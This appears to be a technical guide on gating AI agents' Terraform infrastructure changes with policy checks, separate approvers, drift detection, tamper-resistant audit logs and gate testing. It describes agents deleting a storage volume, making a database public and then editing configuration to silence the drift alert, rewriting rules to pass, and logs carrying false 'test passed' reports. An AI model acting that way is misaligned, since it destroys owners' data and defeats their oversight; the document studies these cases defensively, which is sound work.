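Separate owners matter most when a change is approved. The Open Source Security Foundation's *repository_allows_review_requester_to_approve_their_own_request* check flags repositories where people can approve their own changes. A team using agents can pass this check without getting a second opinion. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to loosen a rule, then approve the proposal that the agent opens under its own name. The repository records two parties, but only one person has thought about the change. The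 approver should be someone who did not give the agent the task.

Merging a policy change often puts it into force at once. HCP Terraform, for example, automatically uses the updated rules when somebody pushes to a connected repository. A team that runs OPA itself can add a step between merging and enforcement by having the pipeline accept only policy files whose hashes are on an approved list. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) uses hashes this way to fix the approved versions of agents' instruction files. In Madatha's tests, the mechanism detected deliberate edits, but its effect on real teams is left to future work. The list of approved hashes has to be stored where the agent can't write. The pipeline should save the hash with each verdict so investigators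 can later find the exact rules that allowed a plan.

Some teams will want to add their own rules. When several policies apply, Spacelift evaluates them separately, and a denial from any one overrides the others. An added policy can therefore block more changes but can't allow any that another policy denies. Keeping the policies separate is important because Rego treats two definitions of the same helper as alternatives. If somebody added a second, looser definition of `permitted` to the shop's package, any plan that satisfied either definition would pass the allow-list.

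### An exception that runs out

Suppose the shop has moved its old product photos to a storage bucket and no longer needs the disk they were on. The allow-list and the data-store rule both refuse to let the agent delete it. The owner doesn't want to allow disk deletions in general, so she adds one exception to the policy repository:

```json
{"exceptions": [{
  "rules": ["allow-list", "data-stores"],
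  "address": "aws_ebs_volume.old_photos",
  "cloud_id": "vol-07a1",
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "reason": "Photos are now in the image bucket",
  "owner": "shop owner",
  "expires": "2026-12-14T17:00:00Z"
}]}
```

A helper looks for a matching exception, and the data-store rule uses it:

```rego
excepted(r, rule) if {
    some e in data.exceptions
    rule in e.rules
    e.address == r.address
    e.cloud_id == r.change.before.id
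    e.actions == r.change.actions
    time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.now) < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.expires)
}

deny contains msg if {
    some r in changes
    r.type in data_stores
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    not excepted(r, "data-stores")
    msg := $"{r.address}: the plan would delete stored data"
}
```

The allow-list rule needs the same extra line, with its own name in it. The exception waives only those two rules, so the deletion still counts towards the weekly limit.

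The exception includes the cloud provider's identifier for the disk because the agent can change an address. If the agent renamed another disk's block to `old_photos`, the address would match but the identifier would not. The pipeline supplies the current time in `input.now`, so rerunning the same input next year gives the same verdict. If any field the helper needs is missing, no exception applies and the rule blocks the deletion.

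The reason and owner's name in each exception are there for people to use and don't affect the rule's result. When an exception is close to expiring, the pipeline can send its owner a message asking whether to renew it. A test on the exceptions file can reject entries that lack a reason or an owner, or that last longer than a month. Zoller describes how Kyverno can automatically generate a clean-up policy in a Kubernetes cluster to delete each exception after a set time.

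An approval should also apply only to the violation that the person saw. By default, Atlantis discards approvals whenever it makes a new plan, and the policy's owners have to approve again. Teams can turn on "sticky" approvals, which remain valid after a new plan if its policy messages contain nothing new. This works only if the messages are specific. The sample rule in Atlantis's documentation gives the message "null resources cannot be created" however many the plan creates, so an approval for a plan that creates one would still hold if the next plan created ten. The shop's messages include each resource's address, so a new target produces a new message.

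### What happens when a model writes the policy

Rego is difficult to write, and many owners will ask a model to do it. Human-written policies, the baseline for comparison, often fail validation. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, collected 228 public repositories that use one of three policy languages to control access to applications, and ran each language's own validation tool on the policies developers had written. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the policies failed, depending on the language. The failure rate for Rego was 52.7% (7,967 of 15,131).

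These percentages count policies, so a few large repositories could account for many of the failures. Some failures also come from a policy's environment rather than its rules. In one case, four policy files became valid, without being edited, when the researchers added a missing project file. Some of the Rego failures may be policies written in the syntax that OPA used before version 1.0. The failure rate makes existing policies a poor standard for judging new ones, but it doesn't mean that half of the existing ones make wrong decisions.

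Mostofa and colleagues' system, Reparo, writes a new policy without seeing the old one. It searches the repository for code, comments and documentation about who may do what, and gives these to a model, which drafts the policy. If the validation tool reports an error, the model tries to fix it. A model from a different company then reads the same material and writes test requests, each with an expected answer of "allow" or "deny". Processing one repository takes about five minutes and costs between $0.55 and $1.57.

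After the repairs, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid, but valid policies often didn't give the answers expected in the tests. The Rego policies gave the expected answer in 76.3% to 80.2% of cases, depending on the models. The rate was 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar, Amazon's policy language, and above 98% for OpenFGA, in which most decisions depend on at most one relationship.

Some of the disagreement comes from bad tests. Two people reviewed 130 of the Rego tests and judged 91.5% correct. If that rate holds for the other tests, bad tests can explain at most 8.5 percentage points of the disagreement, which leaves the policies wrong in roughly 11% to 15% of cases. That error rate is too high for a rule about deleting databases. The tests also ran only 60.0% to 68.1% of the lines in the Rego policies, so they could miss errors in the remaining lines.

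### Why separate tests still miss shared errors

Having a second model write the tests helps because it is less likely to make the same mistake as the first. A request can only be allowed or denied, so if the policy and the test are both wrong about it, they agree and the error goes undetected. Suppose the policy is wrong about 15% of requests and the tests about 8%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.15 × 0.08 = 1.2% of requests. If outdated documentation also misleads both models about another 5%, the share of undetected errors rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.012, or about 6.1%. A better model would reduce the 1.2% but not the 5% caused by the documentation.

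Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated because the policy and the tests rely on the same evidence. One of their cases, a photo-sharing application, shows how this might look. The developers' policy let one named user view an album, while the new policies let any logged-in user view it. Both policies agreed with all 16 tests from the two test-writing models. The researchers count this as an improvement because the old rule seemed to be an arbitrary special case, and they may be right. But if the developers had meant to let in only that user, the tests would have given the same result.

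Reparo also instructs the model to follow the code when the code and the documentation disagree. In a gate, this could turn an existing mistake into a rule. If the shop's configuration had always left the database public, a policy based on it would allow that.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates English sentences into Rego, and its tests are even less independent of the policy. The tool splits each sentence into parts, such as who may act, on what and under which conditions, and produces both the policy and its tests from those parts. If the first step drops the words "for their own team", neither the policy nor the tests will include that condition.

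The tool accepted 389 of 485 sentences, and 371 of those (95.3%) produced policies that compiled. Of these policies, 98.9% passed the test that should result in a refusal, and 82.2% passed the test that should result in permission. A policy could easily pass the first test by refusing everything. The second result depends heavily on how the tests are written, and it fell to 62.1% when they were generated with fixed rules instead of a model. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of these failures to the tests, and they plan to separate test writing from policy writing.

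A follow-up paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), compared an improved version of the pipeline with a single direct prompt to the same model. The pipeline produced a policy that passed every check for 50.3% of 372 sentences, compared with 15.3% for the direct prompt. Much of that gap arose because the direct prompt produced code for only 77 sentences. On those 77, the rates were 90.9% for the pipeline and 74.0% for the direct prompt.

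The directly prompted policies compiled and passed a style check despite their errors, so the errors themselves are more useful to an owner than the totals. Of eight sentences that prohibited something, five produced no working prohibition. The policy refused requests by default, but that protection lasts only until another rule allows the request. For three of the five sentences about a person's own records, the generated policy omitted the ownership condition. In the shop, the same mistake would turn "agents may delete their own test servers" into permission to delete any server. These samples are tiny, so they are a better guide to which errors to look for than to how often they happen.

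In *ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025), one agent writes both the rules and the configuration that must satisfy them. It drafts the rules in Rego from an English description, runs a Terraform plan, checks the plan and rewrites the configuration until it passes. A human expert has to accept the rules before the agent checks any configuration against them. Without that approval, an agent whose configuration failed could change the rules instead of fixing the configuration.

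The evaluation used five prompts on one small setup, with models that are now old. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five policies correctly, even without the tools. GPT-4o also got all five right with the tools, but repaired only one of the three configurations that needed changes.

The paper's worked example shows how much depends on the expert. The user asks for a policy that allows only virtual machines with four processor cores. The resulting rule has two gaps that an expert comparing the English with the code could easily overlook. It searches only the top level of the plan, so it would miss a machine inside a module. It also adds a violation only if it finds a number other than four, so a machine with no stated number of cores would pass.

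According to HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies*, a policy with a syntax error or a missing library gets the status "Errored", and nobody can override it, even at the soft-mandatory level. This blocks unchecked changes, but one faulty draft policy could block every run it covers. A team under pressure might respond by removing the whole policy, so each draft should run at the advisory level first.

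### Comparing two versions on old plans

A reviewer can judge a draft policy better by its effects than by its code. The pipeline already has a record of real plans, so it can run each one through the old and new policies and list the plans whose verdict changes.

Suppose the shop's agent often has to replace a server to install a newer machine image, and the allow-list refuses each time. The agent proposes adding server replacements to the list. The pipeline has 500 saved plans from the past few months and gets these results:

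| | New policy admits | New policy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy admits** | 412 | 0 |
| **Old policy refuses** | 19 | 69 |

People need to review only the 19 plans in the lower left. The comparison has to match individual plans, because totals can hide changes. If the new policy admitted 25 plans that used to fail and refused six that used to pass, the number admitted would also rise by 19.

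Of the 19 plans, 14 replace the web server with a newer approved image, and four replace a test server. The last replaces a server where an agent had stored product images because the policy wouldn't let it create a bucket. Admitting that plan would have deleted the product images. The reviewer might not have thought of this server while reading the one-line edit to the allow-list, but she sees its name in the list of plans. She limits the new permission to the web and test servers and runs the comparison again. It now shows 18 newly admitted plans, and she approves the change.

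For this comparison, the pipeline has to save the plans that the gate refused as well as those that Terraform applied. The old policy will have admitted nearly all the applied plans, so if the pipeline kept only those, even a policy that allowed everything would seem to change almost nothing. The pipeline also has to save the other inputs, such as the cost estimate, the deletion count and the time, or rerunning the old policy may not produce the same decisions. The saved files can contain passwords, so the agent shouldn't have access to them.

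A new policy can admit plans that the old one blocked even if a test on past plans finds none. If 500 past plans were a random sample of future ones and the new policy newly admitted none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. But past plans aren't a random sample of future ones, because agents will start to use whatever the new policy allows. If nobody has ever tried to create an administrator role, testing a draft policy on old plans won't reveal that it permits this. The reviewer should therefore also read the edit and add test plans for each type, action or setting it mentions.

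For AWS permission policies, the access comparison based on Zelkova can prove that a new version grants no additional access. Replaying old plans tests only a sample of cases, but it works for any rule the pipeline can run and for changes to the exceptions file.

### Does approval become the bottleneck?

One objection is that these controls make the agent wait for a person again. An agent can propose 20 changes a day. If each refusal leads to an exception request, the owner will spend her time on requests and may start approving them without reading them, as people do with permission prompts.

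The objection is partly right, because any change that the policy doesn't cover now has to wait. But one decision about a rule can replace many decisions about individual plans. In the shop's example, each of the 18 plans that the new rule allows could have led to a separate request. Instead, the owner reviewed three kinds of change once, and similar plans will pass without her. If she grants the same exception three times, she should probably write a rule for it.

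She can also vary the review depending on whether a change tightens or loosens the rules. A new policy that only adds refusals, and that the platform evaluates separately, can't let anything harmful through, so one reviewer can approve it after checking that it doesn't block much legitimate work. A change that allows more, or an exception for stored data, should have two reviewers. Atlantis supports this by letting each group of policies have its own owners and number of required approvals. The person who knows the database can then decide about backups, while somebody else decides about costs.

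If nobody answers an exception request within a set time, such as two days, it should be refused. The agent can work on something else while it waits. A repair that can't wait goes through the emergency role, which leaves its own record.

Someone who works alone can't divide duties among colleagues, but she can still separate her own role from the agent's by approving policy changes only from an account that isn't logged in on any machine the agent uses. A delay can partly replace the second reviewer. If a looser rule takes effect only the next morning, she can recheck the list of plans it would newly allow when she is no longer trying to finish the task that the old rule blocked.

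## Detecting and handling changes made outside the pipeline

The gate checks only the changes that reach it. Engineers still use the emergency role, an old script may still contain a key, and an agent may find a credential that the owner overlooked. Drift detection finds such changes after they happen, so it can limit how long a mistake stays in place but can't stop a deletion. An agent that can edit the configuration can make the warning disappear without fixing anything.

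### Two ways to find a change

A drift scan compares the live infrastructure with the configuration and the recorded state. The other way to detect outside changes is to read the cloud provider's audit log, which lists API calls regardless of which tool sent them. According to the *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*, each entry in CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, includes who made the request, the action, its parameters and the response.

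The two methods have different gaps:

| Change in the shop | Drift scan | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody enlarges the server by hand | finds the new size | shows the call and the caller |
| Somebody starts a test server | misses it, since the state has no entry for it | shows the call and the caller |
| Somebody opens the firewall and closes it before the next scan | misses it | shows both calls |
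| A provider bug leaves a new server without its firewall rules | can find it | shows no outside change |
| Somebody deletes rows in the customer table | misses it | misses it |

Some vendors extend the first method by listing everything in the account, which would reveal the test server. Yang and colleagues point out that this requires constant API calls for every region and resource type, which can exceed the provider's rate limits and delay detection.

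A scan can also miss changes to resources that Terraform does manage. Suppose the shop's configuration doesn't specify the hour of the nightly backup, and somebody moves it to the busiest part of the day, which doesn't contradict the configuration. HashiCorp's *Health* calls this "state drift" and states that HCP Terraform's drift detection doesn't report it. Terraform's `ignore_changes` setting also makes it disregard later changes to chosen attributes. Teams use it for values that are supposed to vary, such as the number of servers in an auto-scaling group. The agent edits the file that contains this setting, so a person should approve each new entry.

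CloudFormation's drift detection has more gaps. According to AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection*, it compares only properties that the template or its parameters set explicitly, so an owner who relies on a default value should write it out. It skips nested stacks, so somebody has to check them separately. It can't compare the source code of a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand) or passwords that a service never returns. A stack with no supported resources still gets the status `IN_SYNC`, so an owner should also check the status of individual resources.

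Drift detection also produces false alarms. CloudFormation reports drift if the template has 1024 MB and the live resource has 1 GB. Spacelift's *Drift detection* describes a firewall rule that uses a list of addresses from an outside company. When the company updates its list, the scan reports drift although nobody touched the firewall. If most reports are false alarms, people stop reading them.

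The audit log, by contrast, contains far too much. In Yang and colleagues' largest test project, a scenario's log averaged about 3,736 calls, and only about eight of them changed anything. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* also says that the log files don't list calls in order. A reader has to discard the queries, group the remaining calls by resource and work out which changes are still in place.

Only the pipeline's writing role, the emergency role and AWS's own services should change the shop's production account. A simpler way to use the log is to have a fixed rule send an alert whenever any other identity makes a change there. This needs no analysis of whether the change was harmful.

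### When the scans run

| Tool | When it scans | What can prevent a scan |
|---|---|---|
| HCP Terraform | a set time after the last apply or scan, with 24 hours as HashiCorp's example | a failed, cancelled or discarded run, or a new run that starts during the scan |
| CloudFormation | when somebody starts a scan, or through a rule in AWS Config | nobody starts one, or the rule reaches its 15-minute limit |
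| Spacelift | on a schedule that the owner writes | a run in progress or awaiting confirmation, or a limit on the machines that do the scanning |

An owner should look up the interval between drift scans instead of assuming it. One older edition of HashiCorp's *Health* gives about 24 hours, and another edition gives about four. In HCP Terraform, a workspace's drift page shows when the next scan is due.

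The AWS Config service evaluates rules about an account's resources. AWS provides a rule that starts CloudFormation drift checks periodically and when a configuration changes. AWS's *ConfigRule* gives 24 hours as the default interval for periodic rules. Spacelift's *How do I manage drift detection?* suggests hourly scans for production and daily or less frequent scans for stable systems.

An agent's failed run can stop HCP Terraform's scans. HashiCorp states that any failed run, even a plan-only one, pauses them until a later run succeeds. If the shop's agent gets a planning error on Friday evening and leaves it until Monday, HCP Terraform won't scan the workspace all weekend. It would then miss a manual change like the last one, when somebody enlarged the server over a weekend.

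Successful runs also postpone the scans, since each apply restarts the wait for the next one. This matters less because the plan before each apply also reads the live settings, unless someone has told Terraform to skip the refresh. But drift found this way appears inside a plan for another change, where a reviewer may overlook it.

The owner can schedule her own plan-only run, separate from the agent's work, and set an alert for when the last completed run is more than a day old. Like any other plan, this run should use the read-only planning role.

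### Hours to detect, seconds to delete

If a scan runs every T hours and someone makes a change at a random time, the change goes undetected for T/2 hours on average and T hours at most, plus the time the scan takes. Excluding scan time, scanning every 24 hours gives an average of 12 hours and a maximum of 24, and scanning hourly reduces these to 30 minutes and one hour.

These figures assume that the change is still in place when the scan runs. If somebody reverses a change after d hours, where d is less than the scan interval T, the chance that a scan detects it is d/T. A daily scan therefore has a 2/24 chance, or about 8%, of detecting a firewall that was open for two hours.

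The audit log is faster. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers logs an average of about five minutes after an API call, though this time isn't guaranteed.

The agent at PocketOS deleted the storage volume in nine seconds, so scanning at any practical interval would not have saved it. The average wait for a daily scan is 4,800 times as long, and even five minutes is 33 times as long.

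Drift detection limits the loss from damage that grows steadily and that somebody can undo. If the damage costs c per hour, scans run every T hours, and a person responds within r hours of the report, the loss is at most c × (T + r), ignoring the length of the scan. For example, if somebody enlarges the shop's server by hand and adds $2 an hour to the bill, a daily scan and a response within three hours limit the loss to $54.

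Other losses can happen almost immediately. If somebody makes the database public, a stranger might copy the customer table in the first ten minutes, and making it private again the next morning won't get the data back. A deletion does all its damage at once, although prompt detection still helps the owner find a backup before it expires.

The most valuable drift reports are about weakened safeguards. If somebody turns off deletion protection or shortens the backup retention period by hand, nothing has been lost yet, so a daily scan gives the owner a good chance of restoring the setting before she needs it.

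### Restoring the configuration or accepting the change

Once the owner knows about a difference, she can reapply the configuration to restore the old setting, or accept the change by editing the configuration to match the cloud. Either option can do harm if she chooses it carelessly.

Restoring the earlier configuration can undo a repair. Someone enlarged the shop's server because the website was struggling, so returning it to its old size could bring the website down again. AWS (2025) cited changes made during incidents as a reason for drift-aware change sets, a new kind of CloudFormation preview.

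An ordinary change set compares only the two templates, while a drift-aware one also reads the live resource. Suppose the last template specified a small server, somebody enlarged it to large by hand, and an agent now proposes medium:

| Preview | Comparison | What a reviewer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change set | small to medium | the server will get bigger |
| Drift-aware change set | large to medium | the server will get smaller |

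According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, these change sets also bring every resource in the stack back in line with the template, even resources the new template doesn't change. An agent's one-line edit to a tag could therefore reverse several manual repairs elsewhere in the stack. The preview would list them, but a reviewer who expected one tag might not read that far. For some resource types, and for secrets, AWS uses the old comparison instead, and the change set can't restore properties that are fixed when AWS creates a resource.

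Another danger is that a recreated resource may lack the original's data. If somebody deletes the shop's database by hand, the next plan will propose a new one with the right name, size and encryption setting but no customers or orders. The website might even appear to work. The shop's allow-list blocks this plan because agents may not create databases, which gives a person time to restore the backup instead.

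Some tools can reverse drift automatically. Spacelift generally recommends turning this on, and its automatic repairs follow the same policies and approval settings as other runs. But if the drift scan fails, Spacelift starts a repair run anyway. With automatic applies turned on, the shop could lose its larger server even though no scan had reported drift. Spacelift publishes a short rule that requires a person to approve each repair, which is a better default for production.

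Accepting a change is safer for the running system because it alters nothing there, but it can make an unreviewed change part of the specification. If an engineer opens a port while debugging and somebody later adds it to the configuration, every future scan will treat the open port as correct. Terraform would also reopen the port if a colleague closed it by hand.

Terraform's refresh-only mode can hide a manual change from reviewers because it updates the state but not the configuration. If a colleague has manually enlarged a server, the next ordinary plan after the refresh would still shrink it, but the plan's `resource_drift` list no longer includes the manual change. The reviewer sees what looks like a routine resize, with no sign that it would undo the colleague's work.

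### When the same agent causes and accepts the drift

Suppose an agent on an engineer's laptop is investigating why a report fails. It uses the engineer's role to make the shop's database public, then finishes the job without reversing the change. The next day, a scan detects drift, and the owner asks an agent to clear the drift alert. The agent changes one word in the configuration to match the cloud.

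| Moment | Configuration | Live database | Drift report | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | private | private | none | no entry |
| After the agent's call | private | public | drift at the next scan | call, caller and time |
| After the agent's edit | public | public | none | the same entry |

A drift report only shows whether the configuration matches the deployed infrastructure. An agent that can change both can make them match on any value, including a dangerous one. It could do this without intending harm, just because it was asked to clear the report. Adding the setting to `ignore_changes` would also clear the report.

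The gate might not stop this edit either. Terraform compares the new configuration with the live database, finds no difference and lists the database as unchanged. The shop's rule on protected settings reads only planned changes, so it never checks the value. The owner should replace `some r in changes` in that rule with `some r in input.plan.resource_changes`, so that it also checks unchanged resources.

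The wider rule blocks the agent's edit because the database would remain public. It still allows the repair because a plan that restores the old configuration would make the database private.

The rule protects only the settings on its list. For any other setting, the configuration, the state and the cloud can't show whether somebody authorised a change. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a check must return the same result for two histories if the records it reads are identical in both. For example, the shop's owner may have approved a new firewall port, or an agent may have opened it by itself and later written it into the configuration. If the records are the same in either case, a check that reads only those records can't show whether anyone approved the port. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record that the agent doesn't write.

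### A log that the agent cannot write

An agent's own log is a poor way to detect changes made outside the pipeline. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Even an honest agent can only log what its tools report.

Some products protect the log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. If the latest hash is stored where the agent can't reach it, anyone can detect a later edit. But a chain can't reveal an action that was never logged. Zhao cites an experiment that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the logs that agent software kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

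The experiment comes from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In another experiment from the paper, a small program reported to the agent that a failed software test had passed, and the same false result went into the agent's log. Comparing that log with the operating system's record of what had run exposed all 11 runs with the false report and raised no alarms in the control runs.

The cloud provider's audit log can serve as an outside record of changes to an account. The provider writes it as calls arrive, so an agent can't leave out a deletion or describe it as something milder. In each region, AWS gives every account an "Event history" that nobody can alter. It covers the past 90 days of management events, such as starting a server or deleting a database.

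For a longer record, the owner has to create a trail, which copies events to a storage bucket. The bucket should be in an account where neither the agent nor the pipeline can delete anything. Somebody with enough permission could stop a trail or narrow what it collects, so the shop's SCP should deny `cloudtrail:StopLogging`, `cloudtrail:DeleteTrail`, `cloudtrail:UpdateTrail` and `cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors` to everyone, including the pipeline.

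Protecting audit records is an old requirement. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a control in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) security catalogue that protects them from unauthorised changes and deletions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a NIST centre has called for agent logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. The same paper warns that a complete log can hold personal data, so read access also needs limits.

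Zhao's method also helps an owner decide what the log can prove. For example, the claim might be that only the pipeline, the emergency role and AWS's own services changed the production account in November. One genuine entry showing a change by another identity would disprove it, but supporting it is harder because the log has to cover every region and every relevant kind of event for the whole month. If six hours are missing and the rest of the log shows no changes by other identities, the claim is undecided, and the owner should find out why the hours are missing.

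The log records which account made a change, but not which person or program was using it. In the public database example, the entry would show only the engineer's role, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity.

### Using the log to decide

When a scan reports drift, the owner can look up the resource in the audit log before choosing what to do:

| Caller in the log | Likely explanation | First step |
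|---|---|---|
| Emergency role | a repair during an incident | ask the person who used it whether the repair is still needed |
| Pipeline's writing role | an apply that stopped partway | compare the calls with the saved plan |
| An AWS service | automatic scaling or an upgrade | leave the setting alone |
| Any other identity | a route that the owner failed to close | remove the access, then decide about the change |
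| No entry | a provider bug, an updated outside list or a gap in the log | check the original apply and the log's coverage |

If an unexpected identity made the change, the owner should remove its access before restoring anything. Otherwise, an agent that still has the credential and the task that led to the change may make it again.

If she accepts the change, the configuration edit should go through the pipeline with the log entry attached. As with exceptions, someone other than the person or agent who made the change should approve it. The approver can then see that the proposal makes the new value official and ends the drift reports, even though its plan is empty.

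### NSync: turning log entries into configuration

Writing accepted changes into the configuration is tedious. Yang and colleagues built NSync, which uses an LLM to do it. NSync reads CloudTrail logs, so unlike a Terraform scan, it can find resources that somebody created by hand.

NSync first uses a fixed program to remove queries and repeated attempts. A model then labels each remaining call as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment, and names the resource. Labeling is difficult because the verb in a call's name may not match its effect. For example, `CreateTags` updates an existing resource, while `RunInstances` creates a new one. NSync then groups the labels by resource and keeps only the changes that remain at the end.

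An agent then edits the Terraform files. An ordinary Terraform plan is misleading at this step because it proposes to reverse the manual changes. NSync instead gives the agent a shorter report that lists only the drifted resources and where they appear in the files. The agent edits, checks the report and edits again. It also reviews its own changes and keeps notes for later runs on the same project.

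Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 drift scenarios in five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources each. They took most of the scenarios from AWS's operating procedures and deployed them on real AWS infrastructure. They compared NSync with a general agent that could edit files and run commands. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model.

| | General agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
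| Correct on the first attempt | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The shorter drift report made the largest difference. Without it, NSync's three-attempt score on one project fell from 0.98 to 0.60. The general agent, which read ordinary plans, sometimes concluded that it should fix the drift by applying the old configuration, which would have undone the manual change.

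The first-attempt score is more useful to an owner, because the other score counts a scenario as solved even if two of the three attempts were wrong, and somebody would still have to identify the right one. A current model would probably do better on both scores.

Even with a better model, the scores would measure only whether the edited configuration matched the altered cloud, so accepting every change was the correct answer in these tests. Yang and colleagues state that some drift should be reversed in practice, but they leave distinguishing it from drift that should be kept to future work. The "intent" they say NSync infers is what somebody changed, not why or with whose permission. If an agent had made the shop's database public, a perfect NSync would write that into the configuration.

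NSync could still save an owner a lot of typing if it only drafts the edit after a person has decided to accept the change. Its draft should then go through the gate like any other proposal.

### RIVA: checking with two tools

A broken scanning tool can make a faulty system look healthy. RIVA, from Abuzakuk and colleagues, tries to detect this by checking each property in more than one way. It has two LLM agents. The verifier reads the specification and picks a property to check, such as whether one machine can reach another. The second agent chooses a tool, runs it and records the result. The verifier must have results from K different tools before it reaches a conclusion.

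The researchers tested it with the open model gpt-oss:120b on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect, locate and explain faults in running services. They compared it with a standard single agent. To imitate a broken tool, they made one tool return an empty result instead of logs or metrics.

| Average success rate | Standard agent | RIVA with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools working | 28.0% | 43.8% |
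| One tool returning nothing | 27.3% | 50.0% |

RIVA can't really work better with a broken tool, so the rise in its average from 43.8% to 50.0% suggests that the benchmark is too small to measure differences of this size. Despite the higher average, its success rate at locating faults fell from 40.0% with working tools to 20.0% with faulty ones.

The choice of K had a large effect. With K = 1, RIVA did no better than the standard agent. With K = 3, it failed every task, because the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to check the same property and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that RIVA should instead continue with less confidence.

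A 50% success rate is too low for a production alarm, though a leading model might do much better. RIVA also shares NSync's limitation, because it checks whether the system matches its specification but not whether anybody authorised that specification. After the agent's edit in the shop, RIVA would correctly report that the database is public, as specified.

Using the audit log as a second source is useful even without the agents. If the log shows that somebody changed the database on Tuesday and nobody has reversed the change, but Wednesday's scan reports nothing, either the scan missed the change or somebody has accepted it. A fixed program can compare the two sources every day and send any mismatch to the owner.

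### Checking again just before the apply

A manual change can also make an approved plan dangerous, because Terraform's check for stale plans doesn't detect edits made directly in the cloud. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary, He and Yu's system for scoring agents' actions by their possible consequences, addresses this.

In their design, the agent has no cloud credentials. When the system approves an action, it issues a signed certificate containing the exact action, a hash of the evidence behind the decision, the policy version and an expiry time. A separate program, called the broker, holds the right to obtain credentials. Just before it acts, the broker verifies the certificate and reads the live infrastructure again. It goes ahead only if

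Φ_drift(E, S_t) = true

where E is the evidence from the time of approval, S_t is the live state at the moment of execution, and Φ_drift tests whether the two still agree within a margin set by the policy. If they don't, the broker refuses the action. For high-consequence actions it also refuses if it can't complete the check.

This check would have stopped the saved plan that cut the shop's backup period from 30 days to 14, because the period was 7 days in the evidence but 30 in the live database.

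He and Yu report that the broker's verification took a median of 0.15 milliseconds. But they describe that measurement as covering checks of the signature and of whether anyone had revoked the approval, and they simulated the cloud services. Reading real settings from a cloud provider would take much longer. Their prototype therefore shows that the certificate checks are fast, but not how long it takes to read the current settings or how often harmless changes would block an action.

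A team can build a basic version with Terraform. Just before applying a saved plan, the pipeline makes a second plan from the same configuration and compares the two plans' `before` values for every resource the saved plan would change. If all the values match, the pipeline applies the saved plan. Otherwise, it discards the saved plan and sends the new one through the gate.

The owner has to decide which differences matter. Requiring an exact match makes sense for a database's backup period, but a server's tags might change several times a day for good reasons. The check also covers only the resources in the plan, so it wouldn't detect a test server that somebody had started and that depends on the firewall rule about to change.

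A colleague can still make a conflicting edit in the few seconds between the second reading and the apply. During an outage, when several people are changing things at once, the check may refuse one plan after another. The people handling the outage should then stop the pipeline and use the emergency role until the system is stable.

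## Testing the gate before relying on it

A gate that has never refused a change may be working well, or it may be unable to stop anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a hook (a small program that runs before an agent acts) that stopped enforcing its gate when a program it needed was missing. It recommends deliberately causing the failures a gate should handle and checking that the gate still blocks the change.

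An acceptance test can check each of the five conditions. A failed test must not damage production, so the shop's owner should run most of the tests in a separate account with the same pipeline, rules and permissions. For the few that have to run in production, she can use disposable resources.

### One test for each condition

| Condition | What the owner tries | Required result | Evidence to keep |
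|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every change passes through the gate | deleting a disposable server directly, with the agent's identity | the cloud provider denies permission | the command, the error and the audit log entry |
| 2. The applied plan is the checked plan | altering the plan file, the state or a live setting after approval | the pipeline stops before the apply | hashes of both plan files, the live settings and the pipeline's log |
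| 3. The plan shows every effect that matters | submitting plans with unknown values, scripts or omitted resources | the gate refuses the plan or sends it to a person | the plan, the message and the person's decision |
| 4. The rules express the owner's intent | submitting altered versions of known bad plans, and similar harmless plans | the gate refuses the bad plans and admits the harmless ones | each input, the expected and actual verdicts, and the policy version |
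| 5. The agent cannot alter the rules or exceptions | using the agent's identity to merge a policy edit, grant an exception and override a failure | every attempt fails | the identity's permissions and the refused requests |

To test condition 1, the owner should work from inside the agent's environment and try the deletion with every credential she finds there. Each attempt has to fail with a permission error, because a timeout or a mistyped server name would also prevent the deletion. She can rule those out by running the same command with the emergency role, which should succeed.

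If a team checks agents' actions in several places, each place needs its own tests. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested Oathpost, which can check an agent's actions in the agent's own code, at a gateway to its tools, at a network proxy or in a coding agent's hook. All four query the same decision service, and their decisions matched in 1,865 comparisons. But the hook never queried the service when a call contained an integer of about nine quadrillion or more. Oathpost's default setting lets actions continue when no decision is available, so it did not stop these calls.

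Shaw built both Oathpost and its tests, so the results may not apply to other products. An owner can still test for the same kind of fault by stopping the rule evaluator, removing the policy file and disconnecting the cost estimator, one at a time, and checking that each failure stops the run.

For condition 5, the owner can use a harmless policy edit, such as a new comment, in case the merge succeeds. She should also try to change the deletion count, the pipeline's definition and any tag that a rule relies on.

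### Changing a plan after approval

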